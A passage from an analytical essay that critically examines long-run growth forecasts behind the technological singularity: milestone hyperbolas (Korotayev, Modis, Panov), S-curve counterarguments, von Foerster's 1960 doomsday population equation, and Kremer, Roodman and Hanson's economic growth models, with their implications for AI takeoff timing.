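| Singularity t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them. The formula for the Modis–Kurzweil list is then y = 2.054/(2029 − t).

In 1829, 200 years before 2029, the rate was 2.054/200 milestones a year, or about one every 97 years. In 29 CE, with 2,000 years left, it was 2.054/2,000, or about one every 974 years. Korotayev rounds 2.054 to 2 and gets one per century and one per millennium. Two million years ago, the rate was about one per million years. Milestones come ten times as often whenever the time left falls to a tenth of what it was.

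The formula can be checked against the gaps in Modis's list:

| Milestone | Years to the next one in the list | Years according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| First mammals | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
| Agriculture | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 901 | 715 |
| Industrial revolution | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics | 50 | 63 |
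| DNA structure, transistor | 45 | 38 |

Of the 26 gaps, 21 are within 25% of the length the formula predicts. The largest error is for the gap after the first stone tools, which is 54% longer than predicted. The fit can have an R² of 0.999 despite errors of this size because it uses logarithms and the gaps range from 45 years to six billion years. The R² shows that the formula gets the rough size of the gaps right across that range.

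It doesn't show that 2029 is accurate. Moving t* by twenty years barely changes what the formula gives for a million years ago, so only the last few milestones can determine the date, and they give different dates. If C is 2.054, the gap after modern physics alone puts the singularity in 2003, while the gap after the transistor puts it in 2042. In his own analysis, Panov assumed that each phase was shorter than the one before by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. Phases that shrink this way add up to a finite total, and his ended in 2004. His list can therefore give 2004 or 2027, depending on the method.

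The agreement between the lists is more impressive than either date. Modis and Panov didn't know of each other's work, and Modis used sources in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were in Russian. The origin of life is the only milestone with roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Korotayev has many complaints about how both men chose and dated their events, and he took the lists seriously only after almost the same formula fitted both. He also points to the similar equation that von Foerster found for world population. Still, Modis and Panov could have shared habits in deciding what counts as a milestone, even though they used separate sources.

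### Why the curve is hyperbolic

The milestone rate grows hyperbolically, though Kurzweil usually calls the acceleration exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in Korotayev's formula the rate doubles whenever the time left until 2029 halves. Starting from 29 CE, it doubles by 1029, and again by 1529, 1779 and 1904.

Kurzweil's own charts show hyperbolic rather than exponential growth. An exponential curve is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, but his line is straight when both axes are logarithmic, as a hyperbola's would be. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil missed this, because a few pages later Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x, which is a hyperbola.

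Kurzweil's wording is more careful in places. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he says that change has been "(at least)" exponential, and he thinks computing grows faster than exponentially. In 2005 he wrote that the rate of major technical change was "right now doubling every decade". The hyperbola gives a doubling time of twelve years for 2005, which is close to his figure.

The exponential and the hyperbola give different rates for other periods. If the doubling time had always been ten years, the rate in 1829 would have been only about one milestone every two million years. Kurzweil also calculates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That amount is finite, whereas the hyperbola reaches infinity in the first third of the century. He says in both books that rates of change will stay finite and that "singularity" is a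 metaphor, so he can't and doesn't take a date from the point where the hyperbola becomes infinite.

### What could produce such a curve

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the hyperbola from the idea that new things are combinations of old ones. They start from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which a system can reach only what is one step away from what it already contains. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as elements are added. Three elements allow 7 combinations of one or more, four allow 15 and ten allow 1,023.

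Most combinations are useless, and large ones are harder to realise. Bellina and colleagues therefore give a combination of i elements the weight αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. Adding up the weights of all combinations of M elements gives approximately (1 + α)^M, so the number of elements grows as

dM/dt ≈ ν(1 + α)^M,

where ν sets the time scale. Each new element multiplies the rate by 1 + α. If ρ is the rate and β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α, it follows that dρ/dt = βρ², which is the hyperbolic law. Their estimates of α are 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

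The model assumes that elements never disappear, that nothing outside the system limits growth and that any combination might matter. Bellina and colleagues make the last assumption because they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones. The elements are the milestones themselves, including the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and the printing press, so it is hard to say what combining them would mean. The model shows that recombination could produce a hyperbola, but not that it did.

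Their study of American patents is easier to interpret. A patent combines technologies, which the patent office labels with codes. The number of codes rose roughly in a straight line until 1980, and the number of patents grew exponentially, with no singularity. A new patent doesn't usually add a new code, so most inventions don't enlarge the stock of ingredients. This suggests that the explosion depends on products becoming ingredients for later ones, as they do in Kurzweil's law.

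Bellina and colleagues also refitted both lists and got different dates, about 2058 (plus or minus 18 years) for Modis's and about 2016 (plus or minus three) for Panov's. Part of the difference comes from their mistake of counting Modis's years back from 2020, when he had counted them back from 2000. This dates the transistor to 1970 and puts the singularity twenty years too late. Correcting the mistake gives a date of about 2038, with a margin of error that includes 2029.

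They don't take any of these dates literally, because they think the singularity appears only when one treats time as continuous. If time moves in fixed steps, such as years, the number of elements is finite after every step. To illustrate this, they forecast successive milestones in 2045 and about 2065, beyond the supposed singularity. But each gap between milestones is about two-thirds as long as the one before (45 years, then 30, then 20), so the gaps add up to a finite total. Continuing the calculation gives infinitely many milestones by about 2103, so this way of forecasting only postpones the singularity.

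Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, looks for the mechanism of acceleration in how AI learns instead of fitting a curve. Today's neural networks adjust huge numbers of parameters until their outputs match the training data. A network later trained on something new tends to lose what it learned before, and engineers can't divide it into parts they can understand and modify. Erden sees a parallel with the standard evolutionary theory of the twentieth century, which biologists have since extended by studying how organisms develop. Erden suggests that AI designers should borrow from this newer work. AI that kept its old knowledge could make discoveries and build on them, and technological progress could then accelerate.

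This argument assumes that ideas about developing organisms will work in software and that present methods can't avoid the loss of old knowledge. The second assumption is doubtful. Erden reports that networks keep their old skills if they train on old and new material together, but objects that this becomes impractical as the material grows. That objection depends on the cost of computation, which is falling. AI systems can also store results outside the network, just as people store knowledge in libraries. Erden may be right that a new design would help, but the argument doesn't show that acceleration has to wait for one.

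### What the curve would mean for AI

Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list gives one milestone a year at the start of 2027 and two a year at the start of 2028. The rate reaches about 24 a year by the start of December 2028, with each milestone comparable to farming or the industrial revolution. About twelve would arrive in 2028 before its last day. At the start of 2029 the formula has no value, and after that the rates are negative, which makes no sense. If AI caused these milestones, takeoff would start almost immediately and most of it would happen within a few months. Korotayev doesn't expect this. He and Modis both think the acceleration is giving way to a slowdown.

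The formula also contains nothing about AI. It relates a number of events to a date and treats all events alike. In 1900, a historian who knew the formula could have predicted another milestone in about 63 years. Modis's list has one after 50 years, which is fairly close, but the historian couldn't have used the formula to predict that the milestone would include the transistor and the structure of DNA. The next milestone could be a machine that outthinks people, a cure for ageing, or a political upheaval like the collapse of the Communist bloc, which is Panov's last entry.

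Kurzweil argues that humans can't think fast enough to keep the acceleration going, so if it continues, machines that think faster must take over. The argument is sound if the acceleration continues, but someone who doubts that such machines are coming can start from the same limit on human thought and conclude that the acceleration will stop. The milestones are compatible with both conclusions, so choosing between them requires evidence about machines, such as the hardware and brain research Kurzweil used to arrive at 2029.

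## The view that the same curve is about to slow down

Theodore Modis compiled the milestones behind one of Kurzweil's charts but thinks they point to a slowdown. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he argued that the acceleration since the Big Bang was the lower half of an S-curve, and that the world had passed the midpoint around 1990.

### Complexity as one divided by a gap

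Modis wanted to compare the complexity that different milestones added, but knew no way to measure it directly. He therefore started from importance. He reasoned that a milestone matters more if it adds more complexity, and also if a long time passes before the next one:

importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

He then assumed that the milestones on his list are equally important, because they are all among the greatest events in history. If importance is always 1, the complexity a milestone adds is 1 divided by the number of years until the next one. The transistor and the structure of DNA came 45 years before the internet, so together they score 1/45, or 0.022. That is more than a million times the score of the first mammals.

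This is the same number as Panov's milestone rate, so Modis is in effect forecasting how often milestones occur. His definition of importance is also odd, because an invention that leads to another great invention within ten years gets less credit for duration than one that leads to nothing for a thousand years.

### The two fits

Modis plotted the scores against each milestone's position in the list, because recent milestones are too close together to plot by date. He fitted two formulas to the 27 scores. The twenty-eighth milestone had no score because it had no successor yet.

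In his exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is a little under half as long as the last. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite total, so a curve that is exponential in milestone number is hyperbolic in calendar time, like Korotayev's.

In his logistic fit, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount that milestone n adds follows a bell-shaped curve:

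ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀)))(1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

M is the final total, α sets the steepness and n₀ is the midpoint. The best fit has n₀ = 27.89, just before the twenty-eighth milestone. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, lists the years in which the two fits place the next milestones:

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
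| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The 2002 article dates the next three milestones to 2038, 2083 and 2152 under the logistic fit, apparently because Modis counted the first gap from 2000 rather than from the last milestone, in 1995. Under the exponential fit, it puts the first milestone 13.4 years away, which is 2013 counting from 2000 or 2008 counting from 1995.

Modis preferred the logistic fit partly because the exponential one leads to infinitely many milestones within a few decades, which is absurd. He also reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of seeing a mismatch at least this large if the law holds, not the odds that the law is true, and 30% is far too high to reject the exponential. In 2012 he called the logistic's better fit a weak argument.

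The difference in fit depends on a single gap. Both formulas give about 61 years for the gap after modern physics, compared with 50 in the list. For the gap after the transistor, the logistic formula gives 42 years and the exponential 29, compared with 45 in the list. But that gap ends in 1995 only because Modis dated the internet to that year. If he had chosen 1983, when the internet's forerunner adopted the protocols still in use, the gap would have been 33 years and the exponential would have come closer. Modis also supplied most of the twentieth-century entries himself, and he admits that he assigned their margins of error arbitrarily.

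### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

An S-curve's ceiling has very little effect on its early part. The three curves below have ceilings of 100, 200 and 1,000, and initially grow by about 30%, 29% and 29% a year.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 200 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 128 | 240 |
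| 30 | 99 | 194 | 848 |

The curves stay within 5% of one another for ten years. A forecaster in year 10 with slightly noisy data couldn't tell a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000, even though the lowest curve is only about five years from its midpoint.

Modis knows about this problem. He fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. Even the low end of that range is above 400 billion, while his fit to recent data levels off at around 9 billion.

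His milestones have the same problem. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a new list of 14 milestones in human history, from the taming of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023, 28 years after the internet. The 2002 curve allowed no gap shorter than about 38 years. The new fit has a ceiling about a third higher, and its midpoint is around 2015 instead of 1990. Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He still concludes that complexity is at its peak, but he now puts the peak about 25 years later.

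### How much growth is left

In 2012 Modis added an argument that doesn't depend on milestones. He holds that every exponential in nature is the start of an S-curve, and he asks how much growth remains when the S-curve begins to fall noticeably below the exponential. If an S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which Modis thinks most people would notice. A trend that has just begun to bend visibly can therefore grow only about sevenfold more.

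Modis then looks for the point at which growth starts to change society, which he equates with the "knee" that Kurzweil sees in exponential curves. In the United States, cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport by the early 1930s. Cumulative oil production was then at about 7% of its eventual ceiling, so it could still grow fourteenfold. He puts the knee for transistors per chip and for world population between 8% and 13% of their ceilings. He concludes that none of the trends behind the singularity has enough growth left to be alarming.

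However, a trend that hasn't started to slow could have any amount of growth left. Modis tries to rule this out by arguing that nothing below 10% of its final size can seriously affect society, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height can still be eaten by rabbits. But computers affect people through what they can do now, and today's computers would be no less useful if engineers could make them another million times faster.

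In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that another takes over when the first reaches its limit. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes in the 1950s until they could shrink them no further, then turned to transistors and later integrated circuits. Calculations per second per dollar kept rising throughout. Kurzweil adds that many of Modis's examples, such as car accidents and AIDS deaths, have nothing to do with information technology.

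Kurzweil's arithmetic is correct. If a new S-curve starts every ten years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, their sum grows about tenfold per decade for as long as new curves keep coming. Modis had already argued that such a series is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there is a physical limit, but he puts it trillions of times above 2012 levels of computing. So they disagree about the ceiling of the larger curve, which is even harder to estimate than the ceilings of the small ones.

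Modis thinks the lengths of the small curves can help show how far along the large curve one is, because they are longest in its middle and get shorter towards its end. Windows Vista lasted 57% as long as Windows XP, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long, so he judged the Windows family to be between 69% and 80% exhausted. Yet he treats the shrinking gaps between milestones as a sign of the first half of a curve, so shorter intervals alone can't show which half one is in.

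In a comment printed beside Kurzweil's reply, Vernor Vinge asks a more useful question, which is how much computing and what software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far. Takeoff can happen on an S-curve, but only if the curve levels off above those requirements, even if growth looks exponential today.

### AI as a series of waves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the idea of stacked S-curves to AI itself. Their main data are yearly cumulative counts of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They add up three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research, and estimate a ceiling and a midpoint for each:

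| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 |

They conclude that the present wave, based on deep learning, grew fastest around 2024 and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. As a check, they fitted a single S-curve to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Its midpoint also falls in 2024, and they again expect a decline around 2035 to 2040.

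The three-wave model fits the counts of systems much better than a single exponential does. Jin and colleagues also tried the log-periodic power law, a formula from the study of financial bubbles in which growth builds up to a critical date. The two models practically tied on a score that penalises extra parameters (168.55 for the three-wave model and 168.88 for the log-periodic power law, where lower is better), but the log-periodic power law had larger percentage errors, averaging 15% against 3%.

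Both data sets end in 2023, before the estimated midpoints, so the ceilings are uncertain for the reason given above. In Jin and colleagues' study, the third-wave ceiling differs by about 40% depending on whether the systems are fitted together or in groups. Jin and colleagues fitted one curve to the total and separate curves to systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between the two. For 2023, the separate curves add up to about 770 systems, the same as the curve for the total, but their ceilings add up to only about 1,190, compared with 1,665 for the total.

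The waves also illustrate Kurzweil's reply. The second ceiling is four times the first, and the third is 26 times the second. Someone who fitted the first two waves in 2000 would have expected AI to level off at roughly 80 systems. Jin and colleagues do expect a fourth wave to begin as the third runs out, but their model can't predict when. The counts also don't measure ability, so they would show a slowdown if companies released fewer but much more capable systems.

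### Entropy and the cup of coffee

Modis has since looked for a physical reason why complexity must fall. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many ways a system's parts could be arranged, and it tends to rise in a closed system. Modis (2022) uses the example of cream in coffee in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. At first the cream lies on top, which is easy to describe. Halfway through the mixing, there are swirls that would take pages to describe. At the end, the liquid is a uniform brown and easy to describe again. Entropy rises throughout the mixing, while complexity rises and then falls.

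Modis defines entropy S as the information a system contains and complexity C as its capacity to take in information at a given time. He writes C = dS/dt, so complexity is the rate at which entropy grows. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the S-curve's midpoint, as in his milestone fit.

The coffee example makes it plausible that complexity can fall, but the equation is much less certain. Modis concedes that it depends on his definitions and doesn't hold in general. It fails even for a cup in which the cream spreads only by diffusion, because entropy then rises fastest at the beginning, when the boundary is sharp and the arrangement is still simple.

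The Earth is also an open system. It receives sunlight and gives off heat, and will do so for billions of years, so nothing forces it towards uniformity this century. Modis accepts that the system his milestones describe is also open, and says the universe's entropy will reach its maximum only after all black holes have evaporated. In 2002 he used the symmetry of his S-curve to conclude that the universe would end in about 15 billion years, but black holes will last far longer than that. If entropy will keep rising for that long, there is no physical reason to put the midpoint of that rise in our lifetime.

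### Korotayev's inflection point

Korotayev accepts the hyperbola and its singularity in the late 2020s, but takes the date as a sign that the pattern is about to change. He bases this on world population, which followed the same kind of curve, with a singularity around 2027, until the early 1970s, then shifted to something closer to an S-curve. He thinks the milestones also left the hyperbola, and that their rate began to slow some decades before 2029.

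The milestones must leave the hyperbola before it becomes infinite, but they could still keep arriving at a steady rate, or at one that grows exponentially. Korotayev's case for a slowdown therefore depends on how closely population and milestones are connected. He holds that their equations describe two sides of one process. Modis suggests that the two are connected because more people have more interactions and so produce more that is new. He finds that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, some 23 to 25 years ahead of his complexity curve. That gap is about the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing.

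Even if the inflection point is real, half the curve would remain. David LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, expects three more phases of development. The next would combine advanced biotechnology with the integration of people and computers. If AI systems learn to do research, the link between births and inventions will weaken, because a company can run more copies of a program without waiting for the population to grow.

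## The view that population and economic growth foretell the next speed-up

Korotayev's case for a slowdown depends partly on world population. Other forecasters have used the same population history to argue that growth will keep accelerating, and some have extended the argument to world economic output. These forecasts depend less on opinions about which events were important, because people and goods are easier to count than turning points, at least for recent centuries.

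### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The paper starts from the usual account of animal population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population levels off along an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that humans were different because they can communicate and so join forces against hunger and disease, which a large coalition might do better than a small one.

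They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

(1/N) dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. If k is exactly 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that fitted them best. They got 2026.87 for t₀ (plus or minus 5.5 years), 179 billion for K (plus or minus 14 billion) and 0.990 for k (plus or minus 0.009). The equation is then

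N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve's typical error for the 24 estimates is about 7%. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so on this curve the population would double in the next 34 years, again in the following 17, and so on.

The 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. The predicted day, the 13th, was also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes, and the margin of five and a half years left him free to choose it. He did not expect the population to become infinite. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he used the equation as an attention-getting illustration. He and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would control population as a thermostat controls temperature, by keeping the average family to slightly more than two children.

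The paper also claims that the trend had been stable for so long that Charlemagne could have used the equation with the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It doesn't show the calculations behind these figures.

### How the equation fared

The table compares the equation's output at the start of each year with rounded United Nations estimates.

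| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | slightly too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | slightly too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | about a tenth too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

Critics expected it to fail much sooner. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. Yet the journal was still publishing notes about its success in 1987, including one that Umpleby lists, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily (2026) that the equation did better than most demographers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13,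 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead in 1994. With the published constants, the equation's prediction overtakes the actual population at about that time, so the two accounts hardly differ.

The equation's prediction of the growth rate had failed much earlier. The equation implies a rate of 0.99 divided by the years left, which is 1.5% in 1960 and rises every year. The real rate was higher than that in the 1960s, so the population rose above the predicted total, but the rate peaked at a little over 2% that decade and then fell. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the world reached four billion people in 1974 and five billion 13 years later, which works out to growth of about 1.7% a year. Over the same period the equation's rate rose from 1.9% to 2.5%. The population's lead over the prediction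 was therefore shrinking for some twenty years before the totals showed it. Anyone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have thought the equation was accurate.

Demographers explain both the success and the failure by the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first. For a few generations many more children survive while families are still large, and the population grows very quickly. Then parents have fewer children and growth slows. In the mid-twentieth century much of the world was in the fast stage. Conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, while a curve that assumed ever faster growth came closer.

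That curve couldn't describe the next stage. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, attributes most of the acceleration to falling mortality, especially among children. Once nearly all children survive, mortality can't fall much further, and biology limits how many children a woman can have. Ediev adds that people already had a peoplo-stat, since in surveys almost everywhere they say they want about two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended.

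The economist Javier Birchenall returned to the forecast in an essay in *Science* in October 2026. He finds nothing wrong with the mathematics, but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. As Nautilus quotes him, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth of the Neolithic, the period when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall also writes that if the whole world's population shrank at Japan's present rate of 0.77% a year, the last person would be gone by 5 May 3108, though he says he finds this forecast unlikely too. A constant 0.77% decline would still leave about two million people by then, so he must have used some further assumption.

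The example of the observer in 200 BCE undermines von Foerster's argument more than the joke about Japan does. Charlemagne's forecast would supposedly have been off by no more than 300 years, but this observer's would have been off by about a thousand. How stable the trend looks therefore depends on where the data start, and von Foerster's data start just after the Neolithic acceleration had faded.

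Birchenall extends the warning to AI, saying that current rates of progress may be real and important without leading inevitably to endless acceleration. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help us tell when a pattern will break, which requires knowing what produced the pattern. Somebody who followed the advice in 1960 would have dismissed an equation whose forecasts were more accurate than the experts' for the next three decades.

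### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He built on work by the demographer Ronald Lee and used population figures that went back a million years. In simplified form, his argument runs as follows:

1. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. If A is the number of people that the technology of the time can feed, the population N stays close to A.
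2. Each person has about the same small chance of a useful idea in any year, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. The percentage by which technology improves each year is therefore proportional to the population: (1/A) dA/dt = gN.
3. Since N stays close to A, the population grows by the same percentage: (1/N) dN/dt = gN, or dN/dt = gN².

The hyperbolic law depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of most other goods. One plough can work only one field at a time, but every farmer can use the same design for a plough. Ten million people will have ten times as many ideas as one million, and each idea will help ten times as many people.

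Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger regions, which had begun with more people, had denser populations and better technology. Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, and the Americas were ahead of Australia and Tasmania. This test doesn't depend on estimates of how fast populations grew thousands of years ago. But it has very few cases, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

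The mechanism can also explain why hyperbolic growth ended. The first step failed when people began to use better technology to raise their incomes instead of having more children. If N then levels off, so does the growth rate of technology, gN, and technology grows only exponentially. More people in research, or better education, can raise the growth rate for a while, but not for ever.

Korotayev treats population and milestones as aspects of one process, which Bellina and colleagues consider a mistake. The hyperbola for population describes the number of people, while the one for milestones describes how often they occur, and the number of milestones grows far more slowly. Bellina and colleagues derive the population curve from interactions between pairs of people and the milestone curve from combinations of any size. If they are right, the slowdown in births is weaker evidence about milestones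 than Korotayev supposes.

### Random histories of the world economy

In a 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought it was a better guide to the capacity for innovation than population. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), which comes to $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

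A smooth curve of von Foerster's type fits this series well and becomes infinite in 2047, but it leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman therefore built a stochastic model, in which output tends to grow faster as it gets larger but also receives random shocks at every moment. Each run gives a different history. In one of twenty runs starting in 10,000 BCE, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE.

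Infinite output remained almost certain even with randomness, which Roodman had hoped would make it merely possible. When the model starts from 10,000 BCE, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 100 million, and the median year in which it does is 1527. When the model starts from the actual output of 2019, the estimated median is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 2031 to 2063.

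That range is the margin of error for the median. It doesn't account for how far random shocks could move the explosion from the median, or for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman's own test suggests that it is. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to one date and simulated many paths to the next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the model were correct. The four values since 1990 were all low. So the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

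Recent growth has fallen short of Roodman's smooth curve, which reaches $500 trillion ten years before the end and about $30,700 trillion one year before it. Output on the curve is therefore proportional to 1/(time left)^1.79, and its growth rate is 1.79 divided by the years left, or 6.4% a year for 2019. Actual output took 19 years to double, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

Roodman also shows that ordinary economics can produce this kind of growth. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Reinvestment also quadruples, so each input gains four units in the next generation, rising from two to six. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output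 by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase the generation before.

Standard growth models, of which Robert Solow's is the best known, avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, regardless of the economy's wealth. This keeps growth steady but implies that rich countries' spending on research makes no difference. Roodman's model is more realistic about research but less realistic about how long inventions take to spread, and he points out that these delays are enough to prevent growth from becoming infinite.

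He doesn't treat 2047 as the date of any particular event. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same model gave an explosion followed by a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and that another explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues, with AI as its most plausible cause. He bases the conclusion about AI on what he knows about computers, since none of his models includes AI.

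### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same record as a few long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of world product with three such exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. A new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy, grows much faster than the old one and eventually dominates.

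In a later essay, Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, puts an earlier mode in front of these, the growth of the largest animal brains. His figures imply the following sequence:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 225,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry, twentieth century | 15 years | 60 times |
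| Industry, expected final pace | 6 years | 150 times |

Industry has two rows because Hanson thought the change from farming was still under way and that the doubling time would eventually fall to about six years.

Hanson forecast the next mode's doubling time by dividing the present doubling time by a typical ratio between successive modes. Six years divided by 150 is about 15 days, and six years divided by 250 is about nine days, so he expected a doubling time "measured in days, not years". If industry's doubling time stays at 15 years and the next ratio is only 60, the next doubling time is three months.

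The date of the next speed-up is estimated from how much the economy grew in each mode. Hanson found that each one multiplied world product by a few hundred, or about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256). If the industrial mode does the same, the date depends on how many of its doublings are left. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong and lists doublings of world output that ended in 1765, 1860, 1900, 1940, 1960, 1975 and 1995. Another had ended by about 2015. If each further doubling takes twenty years, the eighth ends in 2035 counting from 1765, in 2055 counting from 1860 and in 2075 counting from 1900. All three dates are within the century that Hanson allowed.

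The change would be quick. If the new mode started as a thousandth of the economy and doubled every two weeks, it would match the rest of the economy after ten doublings, or twenty weeks. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later statement of the forecast, allows five years for the change and predicts that the economy will then double every month or faster. In AI terms, this is a forecast of both the timing and the speed of takeoff.

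The ratios don't indicate what would cause the next mode. In a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson argued that machine intelligence was the most likely cause, because human labour is the most important input to the economy. A factory that could copy itself in two weeks would soon run out of workers, since new ones take about twenty years to grow up. Better energy sources or materials wouldn't remove this limit, but machines that can do the work of people would, because factories could then produce workers as well as goods. This argument doesn't depend on the ratios and is more persuasive than they are. However, it shows only that something must replace human workers if the economy is to double every few weeks, and gives no reason to believe that the economy will grow that fast.

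Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, and his forecasts have varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected one within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, he used a model of the supply of and demand for investment instead, and put the change about 150 years away.

Three ratios (150, 250 and 60) are too few to narrow this down. If they are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the usual 95% prediction range for a fourth runs from about 4 to about 4,800. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by ratios in that range gives a next doubling time of between about a day and about four years. Even this range assumes that there will be another mode, and that brain size belongs in the same series as economic output. The date has even less support, because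 foraging and farming are the only completed economic modes to compare with industry.

As part of his forecast, Hanson expected the time output takes to double to shorten from about 15 years in the twentieth century towards six. The doubling up to 2019 took 19 years. A slow approach to six years could still begin later, but so far the doubling time has lengthened.

### A steady curve or a few jumps

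On Roodman's hyperbolic curve, growth was speeding up all along, and the industrial revolution was a particularly fast stretch of a single process. On Hanson's account of separate growth modes, the growth rate stayed steady for thousands of years and then jumped.

Von Foerster's curve and Hanson's growth modes differ most over the period between the first farms and the first factories. On von Foerster's curve, the doubling time was about 3,500 years in 5000 BCE, 1,000 years in 1 CE and 260 years in 1500. In Hanson's farming mode, it was 900 years throughout. Good population figures for those dates would show which is right.

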